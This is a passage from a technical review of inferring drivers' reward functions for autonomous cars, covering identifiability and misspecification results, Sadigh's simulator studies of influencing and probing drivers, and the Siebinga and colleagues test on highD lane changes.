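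One is *potential shaping*. The modeller gives each state s a value V(s), and adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If V is 5 in the left lane and 0 in the right, a driver gets nearly 5 extra for moving left, loses 5 for moving back, and loses a little for each step spent in the left lane. Over a whole drive, the extra terms cancel except for −V(s₀), which doesn't affect any choice because it depends only on where the driver started. A driver who enjoys moving left and dislikes moving back by a matching amount therefore drives exactly like one who has neither preference.

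The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a driver pulls out in front of a car that brakes nine times out of ten. A reward of −1 whatever happens has the same average as a reward of 0 if the car brakes and −10 if it does not.

For a noisily rational driver, these changes are harmless while circumstances stay the same, because all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order. We learn less from a deterministic driver. If someone passes the truck every morning, we learn that passing is better than following or taking the next exit, but not which of those two comes second. A noisily rational driver occasionally departs from the best action, which gives us this information, so some noise makes the reward easier to infer.

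Two rewards that produce the same behaviour can diverge when circumstances change. On a road where the other car brakes only half the time, the reward of −1 is still worth −1 on average, but the alternative is now worth −5. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward has an alternative that produces identical behaviour in the original setting. After any change to the discount factor or the probabilities of what happens next, the two rewards are as far apart as Skalse and Abate's scale allows. This is a serious objection if the reward may take any form, because one reason for estimating a reward was to apply it to new traffic.

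A linear reward with fixed features cannot take every form. Sadigh's five features, for instance, cannot reward a driver for entering a lane and penalise the driver for leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the permitted rewards can remove ambiguity. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, for example, it cannot be shifted between the possible outcomes of that action. Assuming linearity therefore helps with inferring a driver's reward, provided that the reward really is linear in the chosen features.

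When the recorded situations are too similar, different weights can explain the driver's choices equally well. In the truck example, changing lane lowered the squared speed gap by 21 and raised closeness by 0.5. With weights of −0.04 on the squared speed gap and −1 on closeness, changing lane had an advantage of 0.34 and so a probability of 0.58. Weights of −0.0162 and 0 give the same advantage, and so do −0.0638 and −2. We therefore can't tell whether the driver minds closeness a lot or not at all, however many mornings we record behind this truck. We could tell from recordings of a situation where changing lane raised closeness by 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the probability of changing lane would then be 0.51 with the original weights, 0.58 for the driver who doesn't care about closeness, and 0.44 for the one who cares twice as much.

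### Rewards and ways of planning

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how drivers turn a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both R and p.

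They show that behaviour alone puts no limit on the reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, since a planner is free to ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless. Consider three people who pass the truck every morning:

- A rational driver has a reward R of −1.10 for following and −0.76 for passing, and picks the higher.
- An anti-rational driver has the reward −R, which is 1.10 for following and 0.76 for passing, and picks the lower.
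- An indifferent driver has a reward of zero for everything, and passes out of habit.

Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the rational driver to the indifferent or anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Feeding a reward to a planner produces the policy in one short step, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy alone. The indifferent driver adds little more than "whatever the reward" to that description, so it is among the shortest explanations. The anti-rational driver needs only two more minus signs than the rational one.

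They also conjecture, with an informal argument, that a believable account of a real person would be longer than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, so they restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. In any such language, the anti-rational driver is about as simple as the rational one, so the simplicity argument still fails despite both caveats.

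Watching the person in more situations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this problem with ordinary ambiguity about rewards, which an observer could reduce by watching an optimal driver on many kinds of road. To narrow down the reward, the observer has to make what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. The noisily rational model is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational and indifferent drivers from the start.

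How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. All three drivers pass the truck, so a car that only needs to predict what they do can use any of the three. Skalse and Abate note that a program that only imitates a person does not need the person's true preferences. The theorem is an obstacle for anyone who interprets the weights as what drivers want, or who intends to change something that affects their planning. A driver who often brakes late may not mind being close, or may misjudge how fast the gap is closing, and an engineer cannot tell which from a record of late braking. Brighter brake lights on the car ahead could help the driver who misjudges the gap, but would make little difference to the one who doesn't mind being close.

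### Whether anyone could refute the model

In one of their explanations of a person's behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann assign a reward of 1 to the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 to any other. Every driver, however erratic, maximises a reward of this kind, so the claim that drivers maximise some reward does not by itself rule out any behaviour. Calling the reward linear adds no restriction, because a weighted sum with a separate feature for every state and action can reproduce any reward, as Abbeel and Ng point out.

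The claim becomes testable when the modeller fixes the features and the planning horizon before looking at the choices. Each choice then limits the possible weights. Suppose that the only features are the squared speed gap, with weight −a, and closeness, with weight −b, and that a driver makes three choices:

- On an empty road, the driver speeds up, which lowers the squared gap by 21 and leaves closeness unchanged. This requires a > 0.
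- Behind one truck, the driver passes, which lowers the squared gap by 21 and adds 0.5 of closeness. This requires 21a > 0.5b, so b must be less than 42a.
- Behind another truck, the driver stays, although passing would have lowered the squared gap by 25 and added only 0.4 of closeness. This requires 25a < 0.4b, so b must be more than 62.5a.

No weights meet all three conditions. Unless the driver was indifferent between the options, they do not maximise any linear reward in these features over this horizon.

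A modeller who can add a feature to the reward or lengthen the planning horizon after seeing how a driver behaved can always make the model fit that behaviour. But the revised model must also fit the driver's other journeys, which it may fail to do.

With five features, some set of weights will fit any five choices if the differences between the options are linearly independent, so the data can contradict the model only from the sixth choice onwards. A noisily rational driver could make any choice, so the model has to be tested statistically, by checking whether weights fitted to some choices predict new ones better than chance or another model does.

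### When the model of the driver is slightly wrong

No real driver will match any of these models exactly, so it matters how quickly the error in the inferred reward grows with the mismatch. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst who assumes one model while the data come from another. They accept the inferred reward if it has the same best policies as the true one or, on a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. They published earlier versions of these results in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and versions that measure the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

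Their results distinguish two kinds of noisily rational driver. A Boltzmann-rational driver, in their sense, weighs each action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. A maximum-entropy driver, such as Sadigh's, also allows for noise in the later actions.

| Model the analyst assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
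|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action remains possible and the best are still the most likely | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum-entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

The deterministic model does worst because it treats everything a driver does as the best available action, so it interprets every mistake as a preference. The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. It allows any pattern of mistakes, as long as the driver takes the best action more often than any other. When passing is better, a driver who passes on six mornings out of ten meets this condition, but one who follows on six mornings out of ten because they misjudge the truck's speed does not.

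The maximum-entropy driver can fail the same condition without any bias. Suppose that following the truck, with a reward of −1.10, leaves three equally good ways to continue, while passing, with a reward of −0.76, leaves only one. The exponential of the reward is 0.333 for each way of following and 0.468 for passing. Although passing is better, the driver follows with probability 0.68 because there are more ways to follow.

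Mistakes about the driver's foresight are more damaging than mistakes about noise. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is safe if the analyst has the discount factor or the probabilities of what happens next wrong, however small the error. The inferred reward can then be at least halfway from the true reward to its opposite on their scale. Driver models are least realistic on these points, because they assume perfect foresight and very short horizons.

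Potential shaping explains why a tiny error can do so much. If the analyst assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the true one is γ₂, the extra terms no longer cancel, and what remains is

(γ₁ − γ₂) · [V(s₁) + γ₂V(s₂) + γ₂²V(s₃) + …]

Using a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.94 leaves an error of one hundredth of V at each step. If V is 1,000 in the left lane, the error is 10 units per step, compared with a true reward of about 1. Any error in the discount factor, however small, outweighs the true reward if V is large enough.

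The proof therefore depends on allowing rewards to contain an enormous V. Such a reward has no visible effect under the assumed discount factor, so a sufficiently flexible method could return it. A reward with five fixed features generally could not contain such a V. The result is more worrying for flexible rewards, such as neural networks, than for the linear driver model, although Skalse and Abate do not prove that the linear model is safe. Their theorems also assume unlimited data, finitely many states and actions, and a single decision-maker with a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, so they do not apply directly to Sadigh's driver.

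Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming more. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, which are the weights when the reward is linear.

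Hong and colleagues first show that a model of a human can be almost exactly right and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of the human's reward. For any set of recordings with continuous actions, such as steering, they construct a possible human who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in this human's inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value. The proof works by making the human unusually likely to take the exact actions in the recordings. For example, a driver might be a billion times more likely than the model assumes to turn the wheel by 2.137 degrees, but only within a range so narrow that the overall distribution hardly changes. If the recordings happen to contain 2.137 degrees, the inferred reward will be badly wrong. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived,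 which seems right.

A condition called *strong log-concavity* excludes such cases. Roughly, as a weight rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If both the real human and the assumed model meet this condition with a constant c, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 2/c times the error in the model.

A linear reward goes part of the way towards meeting the condition. For a maximum-entropy driver whose controls u produce the feature totals F(u),

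log P(u) = w · F(u) − log ∫ exp(w · F(ũ)) dũ

The first term is linear in the weights and the integral term curves in only one direction, so the log-probability never has two peaks. The constant c also depends on how much the features vary between the driver's options. With only two options behind the truck, one combination of the two weights has no effect on the choice, which is why −0.0162 and 0 could be mistaken for −0.04 and −1. c is then zero, and the theorem gives no limit. Real drivers also have to satisfy the condition, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

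Their limits can be very loose even where they apply. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the model assumes, they prove that the model's error is at most

2 · A · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where A is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward per step, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 100. A model that chose among the five actions at random would have an error of at most 1.6. The formula guarantees that the error shrinks to nothing as the two discount factors converge, but says little about an error of ordinary size.

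The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid who underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued the future, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the human whose aim was to be inferred. They mixed this program in varying proportions with a near-perfect player to produce models of increasing accuracy. Estimates of what the human was aiming for improved as the models became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

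Each of these tests had only one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. A driver model has to recover the trade-offs between several weights, and an error in one weight can make up for an error in another. Skalse and Abate argue against the theory that two rewards with similar parameters can lead to very different behaviour, and that the assumption that a single reward fits the data best is usually false. They also consider the strong log-concavity condition opaque and mostly unexamined by Hong and colleagues. These objections are fair, but a driver model with a few fixed features and varied recordings comes closer to meeting the theory's assumptions than most applications do.

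### Allowing for a driver's biases

If errors in the inferred reward come from using the wrong model of behaviour, a better model should reduce them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in randomly generated decision problems and in a car environment. They inferred each person's reward twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming the person was Boltzmann-rational. The loss from assuming the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases.

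One of their examples is a short-sighted person on a grid, who looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further off. An analyst who assumes long foresight concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. On the motorway, a driver who passes a truck just before the exit and then misses the exit would seem to that analyst not to care about it. An analyst who uses a horizon as short as the one Siebinga and colleagues used is more likely to make the opposite mistake and assume too little foresight. A driver who moves left early because of a slow truck far ahead would then seem to prefer the left lane.

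Hong and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues with showing that a person whose irrationality the analyst understands can reveal more about the reward than a perfect decision-maker does. The truck example shows how this could happen. With a weight of −0.04 on the squared speed gap, a perfect driver passes for every closeness weight from 0 to −1.68, so watching this driver pass does not narrow down the weight within that range. A noisily rational driver's probability of passing falls from 0.70 to 0.50 over the same range, so an analyst who watches for enough mornings can estimate the weight from how often the driver passes. The advantage disappears if the analyst assumes the wrong noise level, because the same frequency then implies a different weight.

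The analyst seldom knows a driver's biases in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn them from demonstrations on several similar tasks, with separate steps for the bias and the reward. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this difficulty, since the demonstrations do not determine how to divide behaviour between the bias and the reward. Shah and colleagues thought a similar attempt promising, with a planning model that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the person. That starting point is an assumption about drivers, and evidence for it would have to come from outside the recordings used to fit the model, for example from experiments in which the researcher sets the reward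 and observes how people pursue it.

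## Simulator experiments with a car that plans by the model

Another way to test a driver model is to let a car act on its predictions and see how people respond, which Sadigh did in a driving simulator. In one study, the car planned its moves to change what human drivers did, and in a follow-up, to find out whether they were paying attention.

### Getting drivers to slow down, change lane or go first

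Ten people took part, eight men and two women, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and saw the road from above in two dimensions. The planner controlled a second car, using weights that Sadigh had fitted beforehand to one person's driving.

In the control condition, the car's reward was similar to the one fitted to the human, so the car only had to avoid collisions and keep up its speed. In the experimental condition, Sadigh added a term for something the person did. There were three scenarios:

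- On a highway, the two cars started in different lanes. The added term was minus the square of the person's speed, so the car earned more when the person drove slowly. The car moved in front of the person.
- The car started ahead of the person in the same lane. The added term depended on the person's sideways position, favouring the left in one version and the right in another. The car placed itself across two lanes, which left the third open.
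- At an intersection, the goal was for the person to cross first. The car backed up slightly.

The planner found these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, by searching for the plan with the highest reward, given how the modelled driver would respond.

The real drivers responded as intended in all three scenarios. They drove more slowly when the car planned to slow them down (F(1, 160) = 228.54 for squared speed), while in the control condition their speed kept rising. Their sideways position depended on the car's goal (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and they moved significantly further towards the side its reward favoured than in the control condition. At the intersection, significantly more of them went first when the car planned for them to (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41). Each of these statistics would typically be around 1 if the car's goal had no effect, and all three p-values are below 0.0001.

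These statistics show that the car had an effect, but they do not directly give its size. If the tests are standard, the F values imply that both effects are large. The car's goal would account for about 59% of the variation in squared speed that other factors left unexplained, and about 33% of that variation in sideways position.

The second number in brackets after each F reflects the number of measurements, and 160 is far too high for ten people measured once per condition. It would be 9 if the analysis used one average per person and condition. The tiny p-values therefore reflect how reliably these ten people responded, and are much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

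Ten people are enough to establish the direction of a strong effect. If the car had no influence and each person were equally likely to drive faster or slower, all ten would slow down only once in 1,024 such studies. But ten people are too few to reveal uncommon reactions reliably. If one driver in twenty would speed up to close the gap when a car tries to cut in, there is a 60% chance that a sample of ten contains no such driver.

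Sadigh also plotted the real drivers' paths alongside that of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly. The real drivers moved in the same direction as the simulated one but did not match it, which she explains by saying that "real users do not act exactly as the model would predict". She gives no figure for the gap, though one would have been the study's most direct evidence of how accurate the driver model was.

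### Probing for a distracted driver

The follow-up used the version of the planner that keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights, here one for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver. Sadigh and colleagues gave the car a reward for becoming more certain which of the two it was facing. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its beliefs,

H = −Σ b log b

where b is the probability of each kind of driver and the sum runs over both kinds. With logarithms to base 2, a car that gives each kind a probability of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit. At 90% and 10%, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so a manoeuvre that takes the car from one to the other earns 0.53. A manoeuvre to which both kinds of driver would respond in the same way earns nothing. The car therefore looks for moves that would make an attentive driver and a distracted one behave differently. It also keeps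 its ordinary reward for driving well, and Sadigh and colleagues set the balance between the two by experiment.

The resulting car nudged into a person's lane on a highway, braked in front of a person following it, and inched forward at an intersection. The comparison car updated its beliefs in the same way but had no reward for information, so it kept to its lane on the highway, drove straight on when followed, and waited at the intersection.

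In every situation, probing simulated drivers gave the car more accurate beliefs than watching them. When watching, the car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse. This was an easy test because the simulated drivers maximised exactly the two rewards the car was choosing between.

Sadigh and colleagues then recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26. Each drove twice with the probing car and twice with the watching car, paying attention to the road on one drive with each car and playing a game on a mobile phone on the other. The order of the four conditions varied between people. They measured the probability that the car assigned to "attentive" over the course of the drive.

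Averaged over both versions of the car, this probability was 0.66 for people paying attention and 0.34 for people playing the game. For both groups, the estimate was closer to the truth when the car probed than when it watched (F = 1444.8 for the interaction), and all four conditions differed significantly from one another. The averages look modest partly because they cover the whole drive, including the start, when the car had little evidence.

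The very large F value calls for some caution. The analysis included time as a variable, so it seems to have counted many moments from each drive as separate observations. Neighbouring moments are far from independent, because the car calculates each new probability from the previous one. The study still had only eight people in a narrow age range.

The estimates changed how the car drove. When people were distracted, the car returned to its own lane after nudging, braked less sharply in front of them, and stopped or backed away at the intersection. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the longer version of this work, reports that probing improved both the estimates and efficiency.

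The driver model has to do more in this study than in the earlier one, because it must predict different responses from attentive and distracted people. But it only has to get the difference roughly right. Suppose the attentive model predicts that a person will slow by 8 metres per second when the car nudges in, and the distracted model predicts no change. If both models assume the same amount of noise, the car will favour "attentive" for anyone who slows by more than 4. It will therefore correctly label an attentive person who slows by 5, even though the attentive model's prediction was off by 3 metres per second.

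The distracted model is also a doubtful representation of distraction. Sadigh and colleagues made it by lowering the weights on collision avoidance by hand, so the modelled driver still takes account of the other car but gives less weight to avoiding it. People playing a game on their phone presumably care about collisions as much as ever but haven't seen the car. Both would carry on at the same speed when the car nudges in, so it still labels the driver correctly. But when the person looks up, the real driver may brake hard, while the modelled one still hardly reacts.

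Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that their models of the two kinds of driver may be inaccurate, and that a person's state may change during the encounter. The probing itself might, for example, make a defensive driver more aggressive. They did not test whether people would accept being probed. Sadigh adds that in some of the experiments the car's ordinary reward for safe driving was not enough to stop the car from coming dangerously close to the person's vehicle, and sometimes hitting it or leaving the road. She attributes these failures to the car's own reward, so they are not direct evidence against the driver model.

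### Copying three styles of driving

Neither of these studies measured how closely the modelled driver resembled a real one. Levine and Koltun made a small comparison of this kind when they tested their nonlinear method on three styles of simulated driving. They started the learned driver and the human from the same positions, then recorded each one's average speed and how long each spent within two car lengths of another car.

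| Style | Close behind another car, learned | Close behind, human | Close in front, learned | Close in front, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 12.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | 7.2 s | 4.5 s | 3.7 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgating | 111.0 s | 99.5 s | 0.0 s | 7.0 s |

The method captured what distinguished the styles. The learned tailgater spent far longer behind other cars than the other two learned drivers did, and the learned aggressive driver spent the most time just in front of other cars, as a driver who cuts people off would. The learned rewards were also high behind other cars for the tailgater and in front of them for the aggressive driver.

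The learned driving styles matched the human ones less well in detail. The evasive human drove fast but kept plenty of clearance. The learned version drove about as fast but spent 60% longer close behind other cars, which matters to a car looking for a gap to merge into. The human tailgater also spent 7 seconds just ahead of other cars, while the learned tailgater spent none. The styles were deliberately extreme, which made them easier to tell apart than those of ordinary drivers, who differ less.

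### Two goals for the car, one model of the driver

In the study with ten drivers, Sadigh varied the car's goal and kept the model of the driver the same. The results therefore show that a car using this model to try to slow people down succeeds more often than a car without that goal, but not that this model works better than another would.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes the study differently. In its account, the car earned a significantly higher reward than in a baseline that treated the person as an obstacle. Sadigh's thesis describes the control condition only as a change in the car's reward, but the two accounts are closer than they look. We can write the car's total reward in the experimental condition as

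C(u, a) = C₀(u, a) + C₁(u)

where a is the car's plan, u is what the person does, C₀ is the ordinary reward and C₁ is the added term. A planner that treats the person as a moving obstacle predicts the same u whatever the car does. C₁ is then a constant, and the best plan is the one that maximises C₀ alone. Such a planner would drive as though nobody had added the term, much as the control car did.

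The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people respond to the car, but weak evidence that they do so by maximising a reward, because much simpler models also include a response. A planner with the rule "drivers brake when a car cuts in less than 15 metres ahead" would also have cut in. The rules "drivers steer around a blocked lane" and "drivers go first when another car backs away" would have led to the other two manoeuvres.

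An experiment could distinguish the reward model from such a rule by measuring how much people brake at different starting speeds. The reward model penalises the squared gap between the person's speed and the limit, so slowing by another metre per second adds a larger penalty the further the person already is below the limit. Other things being equal, someone driving 10 metres per second below the limit should therefore brake less for the same cut-in than someone driving at the limit. The simple rule predicts no such difference. Sadigh's study could not test this because it only examined whether people slowed down.

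A later paper, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), compared a noisily rational driver model with one that allows for people's attitudes to risk, measuring how closely each predicted people's choices in a driving task. The risk-aware model was more accurate, particularly when people chose badly. For example, it could explain why drivers preferred to stop at a light that rarely turned red, even though accelerating was the better choice.

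Driver models can also be compared by how much they help the car. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) does this with three models in simulated scenarios. With two of them, the car predicts what the person will do before it plans its own actions. The third assumes that the person responds optimally to the car's plan, with reward weights fitted to one person's demonstrations. Planning with this third model took about four times as long as planning with the simplest one. The paper therefore proposes a car that switches between models as it drives, which makes sense only if the simple model is often good enough.

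*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) also scores methods by the reward the car earns. It compares a car that plans with a rational driver model to one that plans with a black-box model learned from data. The simulated driver at first plans five steps ahead, knows the car's plan and maximises a weighted sum of features, as the rational model assumes. The researchers then change the driver so that these assumptions are false. This design can show how much a particular error in the model reduces the car's reward, but not which errors a model of real people would contain.

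### When a rough model is good enough

Sadigh expects her model to make the car a more effective partner in everyday driving, except in adversarial encounters, though she does not claim that it describes people accurately. On this view, the mismatch between the real drivers and the simulated ideal one does little harm, because the car still achieved its goal.

The reply has some merit, because a planner only needs predictions good enough to choose the right action. In the earlier example of a person who partly matches the speed of the car ahead, the model predicted that the person would slow by 0.75 metres per second for every metre per second that the car slowed, and slowing down was worthwhile for the car if this response was greater than 0.5. If the true response is 0.6, the model overestimates it by a quarter, but slowing down is still the right choice and gains the car 0.2 units of reward.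 If the true response is 0.4, the model predicts a gain of 0.5, but the car loses 0.2. The acceptable error depends on the car's reward as well as on the driver, so a model may be accurate enough for one manoeuvre but not for another.

*Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) proposes that a model of drivers is accurate enough if encounters with cars it controls would turn out much like encounters with cars controlled by people. When cars are only following one another, a simple model may suffice, because the details of how drivers judge distance and work the pedals may make little difference to anyone else on the road. But even here, the paper argues, the model may have to include people's tendency to occasionally drive outside the normal range.

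High average accuracy can be misleading when drivers have such lapses. Suppose 99 out of 100 drivers brake when a car cuts in, and the hundredth is looking at a phone. A model that always predicts braking is right 99% of the time, but a car that relies on it will cut in front of the hundredth driver too. A less accurate model that sometimes predicted no braking where people did brake would make the car wait unnecessarily, which is a much less serious mistake. A model's usefulness therefore depends on which errors it makes and how serious their consequences are, and a collision in a simulator has no real consequences for the participants.

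The simulator also favoured the model in other ways. The simulated cars obeyed the same simple equations of motion that the planner used, so the planner could correctly predict how a car would respond to its controls. The weights came from someone driving in the same kind of simulation. People saw the cars around them from above, without mirrors or blind spots, which brought them closer to the well-informed driver that the model assumes. On a real road, a person may not notice the car cutting in, or may misjudge its speed, and the model could then be much less useful.

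Sadigh accepts that a car on a real road would need a longer planning horizon, more emphasis on safety and better models of how drivers differ. Her studies also involved only one human driver at a time. With several, each person responds to the others as well as to the car, and she considers it unclear how to formulate the problem, let alone compute the answer. Siebinga and colleagues write that researchers rarely check how well the driver models in interaction-aware controllers predict real driving, and warn that this may limit the controllers outside the simple simulations used to demonstrate them.

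## The model tested on recorded highway lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues tested Sadigh's driver model on thousands of lane changes that ordinary people had made on German motorways. Of the two interaction-aware controllers they discussed that relied on a fitted reward, only Sadigh's came with enough mathematics and code to rebuild the driver. Most of the rebuilt drivers did not make the lane change that the human had made, and more than a quarter of them crashed.

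### Lane changes filmed from above

The lane changes come from highD, an open dataset of traffic recordings made by drones. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) reports that it contains about 110,000 vehicle tracks, recorded on six highways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. The recorded road sections average 416 metres, so a vehicle is in view for only about 14 seconds. The drivers did not know they were being filmed, so they had no reason to drive more carefully than usual. Siebinga and colleagues preferred highD to NGSIM, an American dataset whose fixed cameras gave less precise positions, and to pNEUMA, which covers city streets.

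Siebinga and colleagues used a program to search 57 of the 60 recordings for vehicles that made a single lane change to the left, and found 5,581. The other three recordings include a merging lane. The researchers advise against choosing scenes by hand, or by details such as a vehicle's top speed, because this removes the variety that makes real traffic a useful test.

They treated each track as a different driver and fitted a separate set of weights to it. They kept four of Sadigh's five features and dropped heading, because cars on a motorway point almost exactly along the road. The fit failed for 2,302 tracks, mostly because the search moved towards weights that would reward drivers for being far from their target speed. That left 3,279 fitted drivers.

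Each fitted driver model then started where the human had started and drove for as long as the human's track lasted. It always chose the actions with the highest total reward over the next fifth of a second, given the exact future paths of the vehicles around it.

### First which manoeuvre, then how

The simplest way to score such a test is to average the distance between the predicted and real positions. Siebinga and colleagues object that a prediction can have a small average error and still include a crash. Suppose two cars, each 2 metres wide, are side by side in lanes 4 metres apart, leaving a 2-metre gap. If the model predicts that one car drifts 2.1 metres towards the other for one second out of seven, the average error is only 0.3 metres, but the cars collide. If it predicts the right manoeuvre at a speed 2 metres per second too low, the average error is 7 metres, but the cars don't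 collide.

Siebinga and colleagues first check which manoeuvre the modelled driver makes, which they call *tactical* behaviour. They examine *operational* behaviour, meaning how the driver carries out the manoeuvre, including its timing and safety margins, only if a human might make the same manoeuvre. The distinction comes from research on human drivers, which has already developed suitable measures for manoeuvres such as car following.

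The tactical stage assigns each drive to the first of four categories that applies: collision if the driver hits another vehicle, off-road if the driver leaves the road, lane change if the driver crosses into another lane, and car following otherwise. This order reflects what matters for a self-driving car's planning. If the car predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will crash, it will take avoiding action, even if the neighbour was going to change lane first. If it predicts that the neighbour will leave the road, it will plan as if there were one vehicle fewer.

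| Outcome | Number | Share of fitted drivers | Share of all 5,581 lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% | 23.6% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| Stayed behind | 593 | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| No weights found | 2,302 | – | 41.2% |

The journal version, *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models* (2022), gives the same counts. An engineer who needs a prediction for every car should use the 23.6% success rate, because the model can't predict a driver without weights. The 40.2% rate is a fairer measure of how well the reward describes people, since a poor choice of target speed may have caused some of the failed fits. Some of the 875 drivers who collided may also have changed lane first, so the share who changed lane at some point could be above 40.2%.

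### Cutting it too fine

Siebinga and colleagues used two measures of safety for the operational stage. The *time gap* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. The *inverse time to collision* is the closing speed divided by that same distance. It is zero when both vehicles travel at the same speed, and rises as a crash gets nearer.

At the moment of the lane change, the mean inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second for the modelled drivers and 0.19 for the humans. The mean time gap was 0.85 seconds for the modelled drivers and 1.05 for the humans. At 29.7 metres per second, the average speed in the data, these figures put the human 31 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 6 metres per second, and the modelled driver 25 metres behind and closing at 12. If they could not complete the lane change, the human would need to brake at about 0.6 metres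 per second squared to avoid a collision, and the modelled driver at 2.8.

Both differences are statistically clear across 1,076 matched pairs, but small compared with the variation between drivers. Siebinga and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the spread of the data) of 0.30 for the inverse time to collision. If they calculated it in the usual way, the spread is about 0.9 per second, nearly five times the human mean. A minority of drivers who pulled out at the last moment therefore probably raised the model's average considerably.

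The model did worse at car following. Human drivers let the gap to the vehicle ahead grow and shrink around a comfortable value, whereas most of the modelled drivers closed in and tailgated. This comparison is less direct because every human in the test set had changed lane, so Siebinga and colleagues took 55 examples of human car following from other vehicle tracks.

Errors of this kind would make a self-driving car too cautious, because it would predict that people will drive more aggressively than they do. Errors in predicting which manoeuvre a driver will make can be dangerous. For example, the car might speed up because it predicts that a neighbouring driver will stay behind a truck, just as that driver pulls out.

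### How a lane change teaches a driver to crash

None of the human drivers in the test set hit anything, but the model produced 875 collisions when it used weights fitted to their driving. To find out why, Siebinga and colleagues replayed a random sample of the drives. In many of the cases where the model collided, the human had moved into a space that counts as too close to another vehicle in the model, so the fitted weights put very little penalty on being close.

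In the truck example, changing lane raised closeness from 0.1 to 0.6 and cut the squared speed gap from 25 to 4. At a speed weight of −0.04, the smaller speed gap adds 0.84 to the reward. If changing lane was the better option for this driver, the closeness weight can be at most 0.84 / 0.5 = 1.68 in magnitude.

Suppose the space in the left lane is tighter, with a closeness of 0.9. Changing lane then adds 0.8 of closeness, so the limit falls to 0.84 / 0.8 = 1.05. The short horizon lowers the limit much further, because a fifth of a second into the manoeuvre the car may already be close to its new neighbour but has hardly begun to speed up. If only a tenth of the speed gain falls within the horizon, the limit is 0.084 / 0.8, or about 0.1.

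With a closeness weight of −0.1, following the truck scores

(−0.04 × 25) + (−0.1 × 0.1) = −1.01

If the driver instead keeps up its speed and runs into the truck, the squared speed gap is 4 and closeness reaches its maximum of 1, so the score is

(−0.04 × 4) + (−0.1 × 1) = −0.26

This driver would get a higher reward for hitting the truck than for following it, because the model has no penalty for a crash beyond that for the highest possible closeness. Following would be the better choice only if the closeness weight were at least 0.84 / 0.9 = 0.93.

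This driver stays in its lane until it reaches the truck, even though the low weight was meant to explain a lane change. Until the truck is very near, the driver can keep up its speed just as well in its own lane. Moving left would therefore gain nothing over the next fifth of a second, and it would bring the car closer to its neighbour, which lowers the reward however small the weight is.

The fitting method never compares the two manoeuvres directly, but it also favours a small closeness weight, because with a large one the human's reward would have fallen steeply as they crossed into the other lane. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that fitting made a flawed reward worse. They would have expected a model with hand-chosen weights to mistime its lane changes, but the fitted weights led to more collisions.

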